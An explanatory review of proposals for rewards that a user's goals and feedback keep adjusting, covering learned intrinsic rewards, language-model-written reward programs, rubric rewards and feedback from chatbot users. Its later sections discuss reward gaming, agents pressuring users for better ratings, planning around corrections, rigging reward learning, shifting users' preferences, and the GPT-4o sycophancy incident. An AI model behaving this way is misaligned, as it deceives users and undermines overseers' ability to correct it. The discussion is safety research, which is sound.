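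New rewards were the hardest kind of request. Compared with an idealised version that had full information and trained in a simpler simulation, the deployable policy did about 2% worse at copying motions, 11% worse at reaching poses and 26% worse at pursuing rewards. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to rewards that the robot earned only within a narrow range of behaviour. They also suspect that the random sample of situations used to compute z sometimes led to a bad policy. The robot's abilities also remain tied to the movements in its training data.

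Besides the user's reward, the robot's behavior depended on fixed terms that Li and colleagues added during training for moving like a human and avoiding damage to the hardware. A user can change z but not the weights on those terms. Fixing the weights is sensible here because a request to wave shouldn't let the robot force a joint past its limit.

*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf et al., 2026) extends the method to goals that a step-by-step reward can't express. Its simplest example has one situation and two actions, and the goal is to choose between them as evenly as possible. No reward for the actions makes an even mixture the single best policy. If one action earns more reward, always choosing it is best, and if both earn the same, every mixture is equally good.

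Their agent learns policies with different amounts of randomness, then searches among them for the one that best meets a new goal. They proved that with exact training and enough capacity, these policies include one arbitrarily close to the best possible, though the search may not find it. The goal can be almost any smooth function of how often the agent visits each situation on average. At the cabin, the owner could ask for a good balance of wood and water over the week. An owner who needs both every day would still have to make sure the robot tracked each day's totals.

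All these agents need someone to specify the goal in a form they can use. This was fairly easy for Li and colleagues' robot because the rewards measured things like walking speed and wrist height. But a user who asks it to welcome a guest hasn't said which measurements matter or how to combine them.

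## Letting the user's goal set the reward

Before a robot can welcome a guest on request, someone has to decide which measurements count as a welcome. Silver and Sutton answer the steering objection by giving this decision to a neural network, which turns the user's goal into a reward and which the user's feedback keeps adjusting. Their sketch takes up two short paragraphs. For a fitness assistant, it might work like this:

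1. The user says "improve my fitness".
2. The reward network receives the request, the conversation so far and the readings from the user's watch.
3. At each step it outputs one number, which might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken.
4. The assistant learns to give advice that raises the total of these numbers.
5. From time to time, the user reports how satisfied they are.
6. An outer process adjusts the network so that it leads to advice the user likes better.

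If the user asks for help with Spanish instead, the network can ignore the watch and return the user's exam results. If the user passed the exam but still couldn't order lunch in Madrid, they could say so, and the outer process could make the network count practice conversations too.

Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of learning. A watch that measures heart rate once a minute takes 525,600 readings a year, while a user who answers one question a week gives 52 answers. This comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is, because a training plan takes weeks to show its effects, so a year of readings may cover only a dozen plans. A world model could help, and Silver and Sutton imagine one that predicts how the user's heart rate, sleep and future messages would change if the assistant recommended a local gym or a health podcast.

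### Two levels of optimisation

Let η (eta) stand for the adjustable numbers inside the reward network, and x_t for everything the network has received by step t. At the inner level, the agent looks for the policy with the highest return under the network's reward:

π_η = argmax_π E_π[r_η(x₁) + γr_η(x₂) + γ²r_η(x₃) + …]

At the outer level, another process looks for the numbers that lead to the most satisfied user:

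η* = argmax_η E[U(h)], where h is what happens when the agent follows π_η

"Argmax" means the choice that gives the highest value, and U(h) is the satisfaction the user reports. The outer process can raise U only indirectly, by changing the reward so that the agent behaves differently and then checking whether the user is happier. In practice, the agent and the network would take turns learning, since neither search would ever be complete.

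Suppose the fitness assistant is choosing between two plans. The network starts by giving one point for every 1,000 extra steps a day and one point for every extra hour of sleep. When the user reports feeling tired all the time, the outer process raises the weight on sleep to three points per extra hour.

| | Extra steps a day | Change in sleep | Score with sleep weighted 1 | Score with sleep weighted 3 |
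|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 4,000 | 1 hour less | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Plan B | 1,500 | ½ hour more | 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 |

The assistant first recommends plan A, then plan B after the complaint. The user does not have to mention weights or know that the assistant is counting steps.

### What the sketch leaves open

The user's complaint doesn't show that the new weight should be 3. Plan B wins with any weight above about 1.7, so a weight of 20 would also have fixed the immediate problem. But with a weight of 20, telling the user to sleep two more hours and walk 5,000 fewer steps would score 35 points, against 11.5 for plan B. The outer process would need several more complaints, or prior knowledge of how people value sleep, to find a sensible weight.

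It could also get the cause wrong. Perhaps the user was tired because they were walking too much, and the lost sleep hardly mattered. Plan B also cuts the walking, so the user feels better and the new weight appears to have worked. Later the assistant finds plan C, which adds 4,000 steps and half an hour of sleep. It scores 5.5, and the user is soon exhausted again.

*Experience Is More Than Reward* lists similar gaps: which observations should become rewards, how their meaning should change with context, which signal should take priority when two conflict, and how later evidence should revise earlier lessons. Silver and Sutton also don't say whether each user would have a separate network, or how long the user should wait before judging a piece of advice.

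Nor do they say how the network would know, before receiving any feedback, that fitness has something to do with heart rate. The obvious source of that knowledge is a language model trained on human text. This would bring human data back into the method, but to help choose what to measure rather than to rate the advice. The measurements would determine which advice earned a reward.

### One reward after all?

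In their footnote, Silver and Sutton interpret the user's feedback as the agent's one overall reward. Under this interpretation, U is that reward and r_η is an intrinsic reward, which the agent constructs to guide its own learning.

The agent could in principle learn from U alone, but it would get only 52 rewards a year. With r_η, it can learn something from every night's sleep.

This reading is consistent with the reward-is-enough hypothesis, since one reward still drives everything the agent learns, including how to build rewards. But it gives up the idea that almost any reward would do, since the agent's steerability depends on someone having chosen this particular reward. The agent also has a reason to influence how satisfied people say they are. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles would have a similar reason to influence people only if they controlled the pebbles.

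### Where the idea comes from

The two levels are older than the proposal. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward evolution should give an animal that will have to learn for itself. They separated the reward, which the animal learns from, from its fitness, which evolution selects for. If F(h) is the fitness that results from a life history h, the optimal reward is

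r* = argmax_r E[F(h)], where h is the life of an agent that learns from reward r

with the average taken over the environments in which the agent might find itself. This is the outer formula above with fitness in place of satisfaction.

Singh and colleagues tested whether the best reward is simply fitness, using a simulated creature on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The creature's fitness went up by one for every step on which it wasn't hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but the creature couldn't eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. Each function gave a value to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

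The best reward penalised thirst, giving −0.05 when the creature was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-only reward also penalised thirst while the creature was hungry. The size of the penalty mattered too, because some rewards made relief from thirst so attractive that the creature didn't eat often enough.

In another experiment, the creature had to open boxes to get food, but the boxes were empty for the first half of its life. The best of more than 54,000 reward functions rewarded opening boxes, so the creature practised on empty boxes for 10,000 steps and could eat as soon as the food appeared.

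These results justify having two levels better than the shortage of feedback does. A learner with limited time and knowledge can do better with a reward that differs from what its designer ultimately wants. A user who cares only about running five kilometres might be best served by an assistant that also earns reward for the user's sleep. But the search would be impractical with a real person, because testing 3,240 reward functions on one user for a month each would take 270 years.

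Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, replaced the exhaustive search with a gradual one. Silver and Singh were among the authors. The agent's policy has parameters θ, and the agent improves them using only the learned reward r_η:

θ′ = θ + α × (the direction in which θ earns more learned reward)

Because θ′ depends on η, the researchers can calculate how a small change in the reward would have changed the policy, and how this would have changed the agent's lifetime return on the real task. They then adjust η:

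η′ = η + β × (the direction in which η leads to a higher lifetime return)

Here α and β are step sizes. Following these effects through thousands of policy updates would take too much computation, so Zheng and colleagues followed them through a limited number and trained a second network to estimate the rest of the lifetime return.

The reward network took the agent's whole history as input, as Silver and Sutton's would. In one grid world, object A was worth anything from −1 to 1, B was always bad and C was always mildly good, with the exact values fixed for each lifetime. The learned reward led new agents to try A and C in their first few attempts, and then to return to whichever had turned out better. In another world, the values of A and C swapped every 250 attempts. The learned reward began to discourage the agent's habits shortly before each swap, so the agent adapted faster. This would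 be useful in an assistant whose user's goals change on a predictable schedule.

The learned reward also worked for agents it had not been trained with, including some that had extra actions and some that used a different learning algorithm. Two methods that transferred a trained policy instead did badly when the researchers reversed the meaning of the actions. If this carries over to assistants, a user could move a well-adjusted reward function to a new assistant without starting again.

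This method is mathematically very close to Silver and Sutton's proposal. But a program supplied its outer objective, and it needed many simulated lifetimes to learn from. Under Silver and Sutton's proposal, a person would have to supply satisfaction ratings over their own lifetime.

### Language models that write rewards

Language models can make this easier because they already contain a good deal of information about which measurements go with which goals. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) used one to write rewards for simulated robots. They adapted Singh and colleagues' definition of the problem, making the reward a computer program.

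Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and it wrote 16 reward programs. They trained an agent with each program and scored the results with a fixed measure of success. They then gave GPT-4 the best program and a summary of how each part of its reward had changed during training, and it wrote 16 more. Five runs of five rounds each produced 400 reward programs per task. The resulting rewards beat rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. When GPT-4 received only the final score, without the summary of the parts, average performance on nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

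Here the fixed measure of success stands in for the user, but in one test Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic summary with a person's written comments. The task was to make a humanoid run, and the person asked for a safer and more stable gait. The robot ran a little slower as a result, but when 20 people who had not worked on the project compared videos, a large majority preferred it to the one trained with the original reward.

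In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a language model writes a reward program from a stated goal, an agent trains on it, and the user watches a video of the result and says what is wrong. Before any feedback, the generated rewards matched or beat expert-written ones on 13 of 17 object-handling tasks. Feedback helped with ambiguous requests. A four-legged robot told to lie down did so on its back. After a comment that its torso should be the right way up, the model rewrote the reward, and the robot trained on the new version lay down correctly. On a block-stacking task, two rounds of feedback raised success from zero to almost 100% in the best case, but helped less when the initial reward was poor. Xie and colleagues gave this feedback themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with ordinary users.

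Later systems mostly replaced the person with a model that evaluates the videos. *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (2025) describes a two-level method in which the upper level evaluates videos and the lower level refines the reward. Both levels belong to Silver and Sutton's outer level, since the robot is trained in a separate step below them.

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) addresses requests for behaviour that is easy to recognise but hard to measure, such as a robot dog's trot. A reward for moving forward can produce a dog that pulls itself along with its front legs and drags the back ones. In ROOT, a video model describes what each trained robot does wrong. One language model proposes the next change, another criticises the proposal, and a third decides. The system stores every reward program with its results in a tree, so it can return to an earlier success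 when a change makes things worse.

On seven tasks, three other video models rated ROOT's behaviour at 4.14 out of 5 on average, against 3.56 for the best earlier method. On the three tasks that people judged, they preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of comparisons, which is a modest advantage. The records of earlier attempts mattered a great deal:

| Version of ROOT (average of three tasks) | Rating (out of 5) | Correct movement |
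|---|---|---|
| Full system | 3.98 | 51.2% |
| No record of earlier attempts | 2.80 | 10.7% |
| No record and no video feedback | 1.84 | 1.9% |

An assistant that revised its reward after every complaint but forgot the previous complaints might do similarly badly.

The ratings call for some caution, because an earlier method scored 3.94 for trotting even though its robot got 0% on a measure of the movement itself. Sadikoglu and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings can't show that the legs move correctly, and they also report physical measurements and human preferences.

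These reward programs are about as grounded as a simulator allows. They compute the reward from positions, speeds and contacts with the ground, and the feedback comes from someone or something that has seen the result. They also turn a user's words into a combination of signals, which is the central idea in Silver and Sutton's proposal. The main difference is how much training is needed when the goal changes. ROOT trains a new robot controller from scratch for each reward it tries, using 20 million to 98 million simulated steps each time. That is feasible for a robot dog, but nobody has a simulator of the fitness assistant's user that is good enough to train on.

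### A rubric for each request

For requests that end in a written answer, developers have found a cheaper way to make the reward depend on the request. They have a language model write a list of requirements for each one, then have another model check each answer against the list. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each question x a rubric of k criteria and computed the reward for an answer y as

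r(x, y) = [w₁c₁(x, y) + … + w_k c_k(x, y)] / (w₁ + … + w_k)

where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

Suppose a rubric for a fitness plan has one criterion of each kind: protecting sleep is essential, building up gradually is important, explaining the reasons is optional, and ignoring an injury is a pitfall. A plan that fails only on sleep scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. A plan that protects sleep and respects the injury, but doesn't build up gradually or explain its reasons, gets the same score from the weighted sum, even though only the first plan fails the essential criterion.

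Gunjal and colleagues found that such sums can be brittle. They got better results by showing the judging model the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating. On HealthBench, a test made of clinical conversations, the same small model reached these scores after different kinds of training:

| What the judging model used | Score |
|---|---|
| Its own overall impression | 23.9% |
| A comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
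| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

In Gunjal and colleagues' main experiments, a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each question. This supports Silver and Sutton's premise that the reward should depend on what the user asked. But removing the importance labels from the rubrics did not hurt performance (38.8% without them and 37.2% with them), so choosing the right criteria may matter more than weighting them well. Gunjal and colleagues left learned weights, which are central to the fitness example, to future work.

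*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to 130,000 requests from real chatbot conversations. The researchers had small models attempt each request, then had a larger model list the ways an answer could fail. Each item on the list became a yes-or-no question with a weight from 0 to 100. A judging model scored every answer on every item 25 times. Where a program could also check the item, such as whether a text used a certain word, the researchers averaged in the program's result. They then trained a model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

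Of the methods Viswanathan and colleagues tried, only checklist training improved the model on all five tests. On one test with several constraints per request, it raised the share of answers that met every constraint from 71.4% to 75.3%. Training with a leading general-purpose reward model lowered that share to 69.5%, but did much better on a test of which answers a judge preferred. The gains from checklists were largest for constraints on content, such as asking for an economic forecast that takes inflation into account. The researchers suggest that a checklist encourages a model to attend to the whole request.

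Every checklist also included the same requirement that the answer address the request directly and in a suitable tone. Without it, models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. Even a reward that depends on the user's goal may therefore need a fixed part, like the terms that kept Li and colleagues' humanoid from damaging its joints.

Later work has combined rubrics with other rewards and extended them to agents. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one study in which verifiable rewards and rubrics together did better than either alone. In another, training models of 4 billion to 235 billion parameters on expert-written rubrics for complex instructions also improved their results on agent tests they had not trained on. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal,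 Amer and colleagues, 2026) proposes using rubrics shaped by subject experts to give agents more frequent rewards.

Like the proposal, rubrics make the reward depend on the request, but most of them give prejudged rewards. For example, one of Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics checks whether the answer recommends about 150 units of bicarbonate over the first four hours, but nobody finds out what happened to the patient. The user doesn't correct the rubric either.

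Rubrics don't require this prejudgment, because a criterion can refer to the world as easily as to a text. A rubric for the fitness assistant could require that the user slept seven hours on at least five nights and walked more than last month, and a program could check both against data from the watch. If the user could also edit the rubric, it would be a simple version of Silver and Sutton's reward function, with the advantage that the user could read it.

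### Rewards from what users do next

Feedback from real users, the remaining part of the proposal, has had the largest trial. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from Meta's chatbot. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, so they trained a model on a million examples to predict how likely a reply is to get one, then combined its prediction with rewards for helpfulness and safety. With helpfulness weighted 0.7 and safety 0.3, a weight of 0.1 on hearts raised the rate of hearts in live use by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%.

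Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with users coming back. If a new user's share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This doesn't show that hearts caused users to return, and users may return to a chatbot without benefiting from it. Putting more weight on hearts lowered the helpfulness score and, most visibly, made the tone more bubbly.

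This is real feedback at a scale no laboratory could match, but it does little to make the assistant steerable. Meta's researchers set the same weights for everyone, so a user who dislikes bubbly replies can't adjust the weights. When a reply contains advice, most hearts are also given before the user knows how the advice turns out, like the health agent's thumbs-up.

The same reaction can also mean different things from different people. Microsoft's *Inferring rewards through interaction* (2023) presents a method for recommender systems to learn a personalised reward from users' interactions instead of relying on a handcrafted one.

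*Synergy* (2026) describes an agent whose actions are scored using later evidence. For example, a user may say nothing when the agent edits a file, then complain three messages later that the program no longer runs. A separate model reads the later conversation, scores the earlier action as −1, 0 or 1 on several dimensions, and reports its confidence in the scores. The agent stores the episode with a value for each dimension, changing those values less when confidence is low. It can then retrieve useful episodes for similar tasks. This reward is grounded to the extent that the user's later messages report what happened. It also keeps the signals separate, but the application sets their weights, so the weights would not automatically follow an individual user's goals.

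### How closely these systems match the proposal

Each system supplies some of what the fitness assistant would need:

| System | What the reward depends on | Is it grounded? | Who or what corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | The agent's history in a grid world | Yes, in simulation | A programmed task reward |
| Xie and colleagues | The user's words and physical measurements | Yes, in simulation | A person watching videos |
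| Sadikoglu and colleagues | The user's words and physical measurements | Yes, in simulation | A video model |
| Gunjal and colleagues | The question and the text of the answer | No | Nobody during training |
| Han and colleagues | Predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety | Mostly not | Developers, who set the weights |
| *Synergy* | Later conversation or test results | Partly | The user's later messages |

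Xie and colleagues come closest to the whole proposal, since their reward starts from a user's words, uses measured signals and changes after a person has seen the result. However, each correction started a new round of training in a simulator. The fitness assistant would have to revise its reward while the user was following its advice, and it could learn only from that user's daily life.

Researchers could test this by giving several hundred volunteers the same fitness assistant, with fixed reward weights for half of them and weights adjusted after weekly feedback for the rest. After three months, everyone would choose a new goal, such as sleeping better or training for a race. If the adjustable reward works as Silver and Sutton hope, the volunteers who have it should be more satisfied by the end and do better on measurements that neither version of the reward included.

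## Whether user feedback can correct a bad reward

If the fitness assistant in that trial kept recommending exhausting walks, the volunteer could complain and the assistant would change its advice. Silver and Sutton expect the same kind of correction to prevent much worse mistakes. Their example is the paperclip maximiser, philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. They argue that signs of human concern could change the machine's reward before it used up the Earth's resources.

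They compare this to how people set goals for each other and revise them when someone games the system or causes harm. As with people, they write, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also concede that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods.

User feedback can correct a bad reward only if people notice the problem in time. Suppose a paperclip factory doubles its use of steel every month, and people start to object when it uses 1% of the world's supply. They then have between six and seven months to change the reward before the factory uses all of it. If its use doubles every day, they have less than a week. The outer process also has to find a better reward, and the agent has to let the change take effect.

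### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to align reinforcement learning agents, thinks the plan will fail. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably consist of such agents. But he expects their proposed rewards to produce agents that cooperate only while it benefits them. His argument has four premises:

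1. An agent can game every combination of measured signals.
2. A user's feedback is one more signal that the agent can game.
3. Adjusting the reward doesn't help if all the available rewards are bad.
4. People can correct an agent only until it is able to plan around their corrections.

Reward gaming means scoring well on the reward as written in a way its designer did not want. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, for example, an agent scored points by spinning in circles while on fire instead of following the course. Byrnes suggests that the fitness assistant could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker. With the earlier reward of one point per 1,000 extra steps, a shaker that registered two steps per second would earn about 170 points a day, while the plan that exhausted the user earned 3.

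A developer could add signals that shaking the tracker can't fake, such as resting heart rate. The agent might then earn more by forcing the user to exercise, which is another of Byrnes's examples. He offers to find a way to game any reward that someone writes down, but that offer doesn't prove every reward can be gamed. The damage also depends on what the agent can do. An assistant that can only send messages can't take the tracker, although it might persuade the user to cheat.

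Silver and Sutton would answer that a user who finds their tracker in a paint shaker will complain. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver imagines a system whose overall goal is to support human well-being. If it made too many paperclips and people became distressed, it would switch to a different combination of signals. He adds that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

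Byrnes replies that such a system could also raise its score by pressuring people into giving positive feedback, or by changing them so that they show less distress. This is hard to dispute if feedback is the agent's overall reward, as in Silver and Sutton's footnote. It is less obvious in the two-level version, where a good rating doesn't directly increase the agent's reward, but the agent may still gain by influencing how the ratings change that reward.

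For the third premise, Byrnes imagines a reward network that sets 100 weights, on inputs such as body mass index, profit and Facebook likes, according to whether the user presses a "good" or a "bad" button. He argues that if every setting leads to dangerous behaviour, choosing between them cleverly doesn't help. That is true, but he assumes that the first premise holds for every setting, and many may be imperfect without being dangerous.

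If some settings are acceptable, feedback improves the odds of ending up with one. Suppose 900 of 1,000 settings are harmful, and users notice and reject 90% of those. That leaves the network with 100 good settings and 90 harmful ones, so the harmful share falls from 90% to 47%. But users don't notice the harm from the remaining 90, so further complaints won't remove them.

### Corrections an agent can plan around

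Byrnes's fourth premise concerns what he calls "the usual agent debugging loop", in which developers train an agent, watch what it does, and change the reward or the environment if they don't like the result. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* notes that experts typically design reward functions through this kind of ad hoc process. Xie and colleagues used this loop when they gave feedback that their four-legged robot's torso was the wrong way up.

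Byrnes accepts that the loop works well today and expects it to keep working for quite a while. It works because the robot on its back doesn't know that anyone is about to correct it. An agent that is very good at planning could anticipate the correction and plan around it, much as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. If its goal differed from what people wanted, it would do better to behave well whenever they might intervene, so that they would see no reason to change its reward.

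This argument applies only if the agent cares about what happens after the correction. If its discount factor is 0.5 per day, a reward 30 days away is weighted at about a billionth of an immediate one, so the agent has almost no reason to prevent a correction next month. But it also has little reason to recommend exercise that takes a month to improve the user's fitness. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same reward keeps 74% of its value, which gives the agent a reason both to recommend the exercise and to prevent the correction.

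Byrnes mentions MONA, a technique studied at DeepMind that limits how far ahead an agent optimises. He thinks it is too restrictive for very capable agents, and he agrees with Silver and Sutton that such agents will probably need long-term goals. The health agents in their paper are meant to plan over months or years, so limiting them to short horizons for safety would remove much of what makes the proposal attractive.

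A reader objected that developers would have to solve reward gaming anyway, since an agent that fakes its results isn't useful. Byrnes replied that a person can wait until they are sure of the result before giving the reward. Most people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. A company could therefore make a lot of money from an agent that would cheat if it could get away with it. He thinks this would work less well for AI safety research, where people can be convinced by wrong arguments.

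Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025. In public talks, he has questioned whether fear of AI is justified. In one talk that Byrnes quotes, he asks whether the threat is a property of AIs, which "don't even exist yet", or something people project onto them. In Shanghai that September, he said that fear of AI is exaggerated and that certain organisations and people who benefit from it stir it up, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). People's motives for worrying don't affect whether an agent could game a reward or plan around a correction. Byrnes points out that Silver and Sutton's paper also draws conclusions about AIs that don't exist yet.

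### When the agent learns the wrong goal

An agent can also pursue the wrong thing even when its reward is right. It chooses plans using estimates of their value that it learned from past rewards. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent learns a goal that matched the reward in training but differs from it in new situations. Suppose the rake always hung in the shed while the garden robot was learning to fetch it. The robot may have learned to bring whatever hangs in the shed. It would then bring a saw if its owner left the rake on the lawn and hung the saw in the shed.

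Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses to try an addictive drug because they have learned to value not being addicted, even though their brain would register the drug as rewarding. Some people with an addiction take medicine that changes how the drug affects them. This is sensible for them, but an agent that edited its own reward in a similar way would alarm its developer.

An agent that keeps learning can correct many of these errors. The robot earns nothing for the saw, so it becomes less likely to bring one next time. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that for such agents, misgeneralisation matters only when an action can't be undone or when the agent deliberately avoids an experience that would have changed its estimates.

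Suppose the robot wrongly estimates that draining the stream to reach more pebbles is worth 50. It drains the stream, the fish die, and it receives a reward of −100. With a step size of one half and no later rewards, its new estimate is

50 + ½(−100 − 50) = −25

The robot has learned not to drain a stream, but only after the fish died. Trial and error is a good way to correct a reward, or an agent's understanding of one, when people can tolerate the errors.

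### What a reward leaves out

Even without deception, an agent can do harm if its reward omits something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L features of the world and a robot whose reward includes only J of them. Resources are limited, so past some point the robot can increase one feature only by reducing another.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and the resource limit is

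a² + e² + d² + w² ≤ 100

Suppose the site starts with high diversity and well-being, but the designer rewards only revenue and engagement because these are easier to measure. The robot increases both equally and uses up whatever it can take from the other two:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
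| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the robot makes things better, which would encourage the designer to leave it running. It then makes them worse while its reward keeps rising. The damage stops at 14.1 here because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if an omitted feature can fall far enough, the total eventually drops below any given level. This holds whichever features the designer leaves out, provided that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable.

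That result applies to a reward that never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied a designer who can replace the reward or turn the robot off at regular intervals, which is much closer to Silver and Sutton's proposal. In the worst case, these interventions don't help, because the robot could destroy much of something valuable for a tiny gain before the designer reacted. The safest choice in that case is to turn the robot off immediately.

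The designer can do better if the robot is efficient, meaning that it gives up an omitted feature only to get more of a rewarded one. The designer can then reward the features that currently add the most value per unit of resource. In the example, slightly increasing a feature at level x adds value at a rate of 1/(2x) per unit of resource. This rate starts at 0.5 for revenue and engagement, but only 0.07 for diversity and well-being. The designer should therefore reward revenue and engagement until all four features reach 5, and then stop.

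Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that repeated updating of this kind guarantees improvement as long as the robot doesn't move too far between updates. This is the best theoretical support for Silver and Sutton's claim, but the conditions are demanding. The designer has to know which features matter most at each moment, and the robot must change the world slowly enough for people to react. The robot must also not interfere with people's ability to change the reward, a condition Byrnes doubts it would meet.

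A reward can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for a step towards a goal can lead an agent to stay at that step. Suppose a tutoring agent earns 100 points when a student passes a Spanish exam and needs 200 days to prepare each student, so it averages about half a point a day. If its developer adds one point for every day a student is ready for the exam, the agent can earn twice as much by keeping one student ready and never letting them take it. Heart rate, sleep and step count are also means to what the fitness assistant's user wants, so rewarding them through a network carries the same risk.

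### Agents that influence their own reward

Once feedback can change the reward, an agent may gain by influencing the feedback. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) compares such an agent to a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The parent's answer determines whether the child's reward will be 10 for becoming a banker or 1 for becoming a doctor. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the easier reward by choosing which parent to ask.

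They call a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can affect which reward it learns on average. Let R_h be the reward function that the agent expects after a history h. The process is unriggable if, at every stage, the average

Σ_h P(h | π) R_h

is the same for every policy π. In the example it is the banker's reward if the child asks the mother and the doctor's if the child asks the father, so the process is riggable.

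Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on this problem in a small grid world. Money lay one step north of the start, a stethoscope one step south, and the parents stood to either side. Each step cost 0.1 points. Two of the results are especially relevant to an assistant that learns from feedback:

- When the agent knew that its mother would say "banker", it walked over to ask her anyway, because only her answer could make money the official goal. It scored 9.5, although going straight to the money would have scored 9.9 under the banker's reward.
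- When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided asking. Without an answer it remained officially undecided, and it counted the money as worth half of 10. It took the money for an apparent score of 4.9. Its score under the doctor's reward was −0.1, while it could have had 0.9 for fetching the stethoscope.

The fitness assistant could do something similar by asking how the user feels only after a good night's sleep. It wouldn't have to lie, and the user could answer sincerely every time.

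An unriggable process can still go wrong. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess player who is assigned white or black by a coin toss and rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the player can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins. The reward is still equally likely to be for a white win or a black win, so the average reward function hasn't changed, but the player now only has to lose. To rule this out, the process must be uninfluenceable, meaning that feedback only reveals a fact the agent can't change, such as what someone wrote in a sealed envelope an hour ago.

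Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". They propose rewarding the agent according to the feedback people would have given under some default behaviour, for instance if nobody had switched it on. This removes the agent's incentive to influence their feedback, and such agents behaved sensibly in the grid world. But it also prevents people from correcting the reward in response to what the agent has done, the kind of correction Silver and Sutton have in mind.

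An agent that judges future plans only by its present reward has a reason to stop anyone from changing that reward, but no reason to steer towards an easier one. The incentives to protect a reward or seek an easier one matter little for an agent that doesn't know how its reward changes or can't plan that far ahead. They matter more for the agents in Silver and Sutton's paper, which would have world models that predict their users' future messages.

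### Preferences that the agent changes

Users can also change their minds sincerely because of what an agent does. Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this by giving the person's reward function a parameter θ, which stands for their current preferences. For the same event, which takes the world from s to s′ after action a, two states of mind may give different rewards:

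R_θ(s, a, s′) ≠ R_θ′(s, a, s′)

Suppose a user at first values a month of gentle exercise at 5 and a month of hard training at −2. After many encouraging messages, the user values gentle exercise at 1 and hard training at 8. An assistant that maximises the user's satisfaction at the time will try to bring about this change, since 8 is more than 5. By the user's original values, the month of hard training is still worth −2.

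Users' original standards may not deserve priority over the ones they adopt later. Many people are glad they learned to love running, and "help me enjoy exercise" is a reasonable request. An assistant forbidden to change what its users want also couldn't teach them much. But if only their later preferences counted, almost any influence that left them satisfied would be acceptable.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what the agent should aim for. Each either failed to rule out undesirable influence or made the agent too cautious to be practical. They also found that existing alignment techniques can reward questionable influence when preferences change. Silver and Sutton's outer process would need such a definition, because "raise the user's satisfaction" doesn't specify which version of the user to satisfy.

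### What happened when models learned from users

User feedback can make a reward worse, as OpenAI found in April 2025. On 25 April it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. In *May 2025 News* (2025), the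 writer Gwern sums this up as RLHF backfiring in a way the tests missed.

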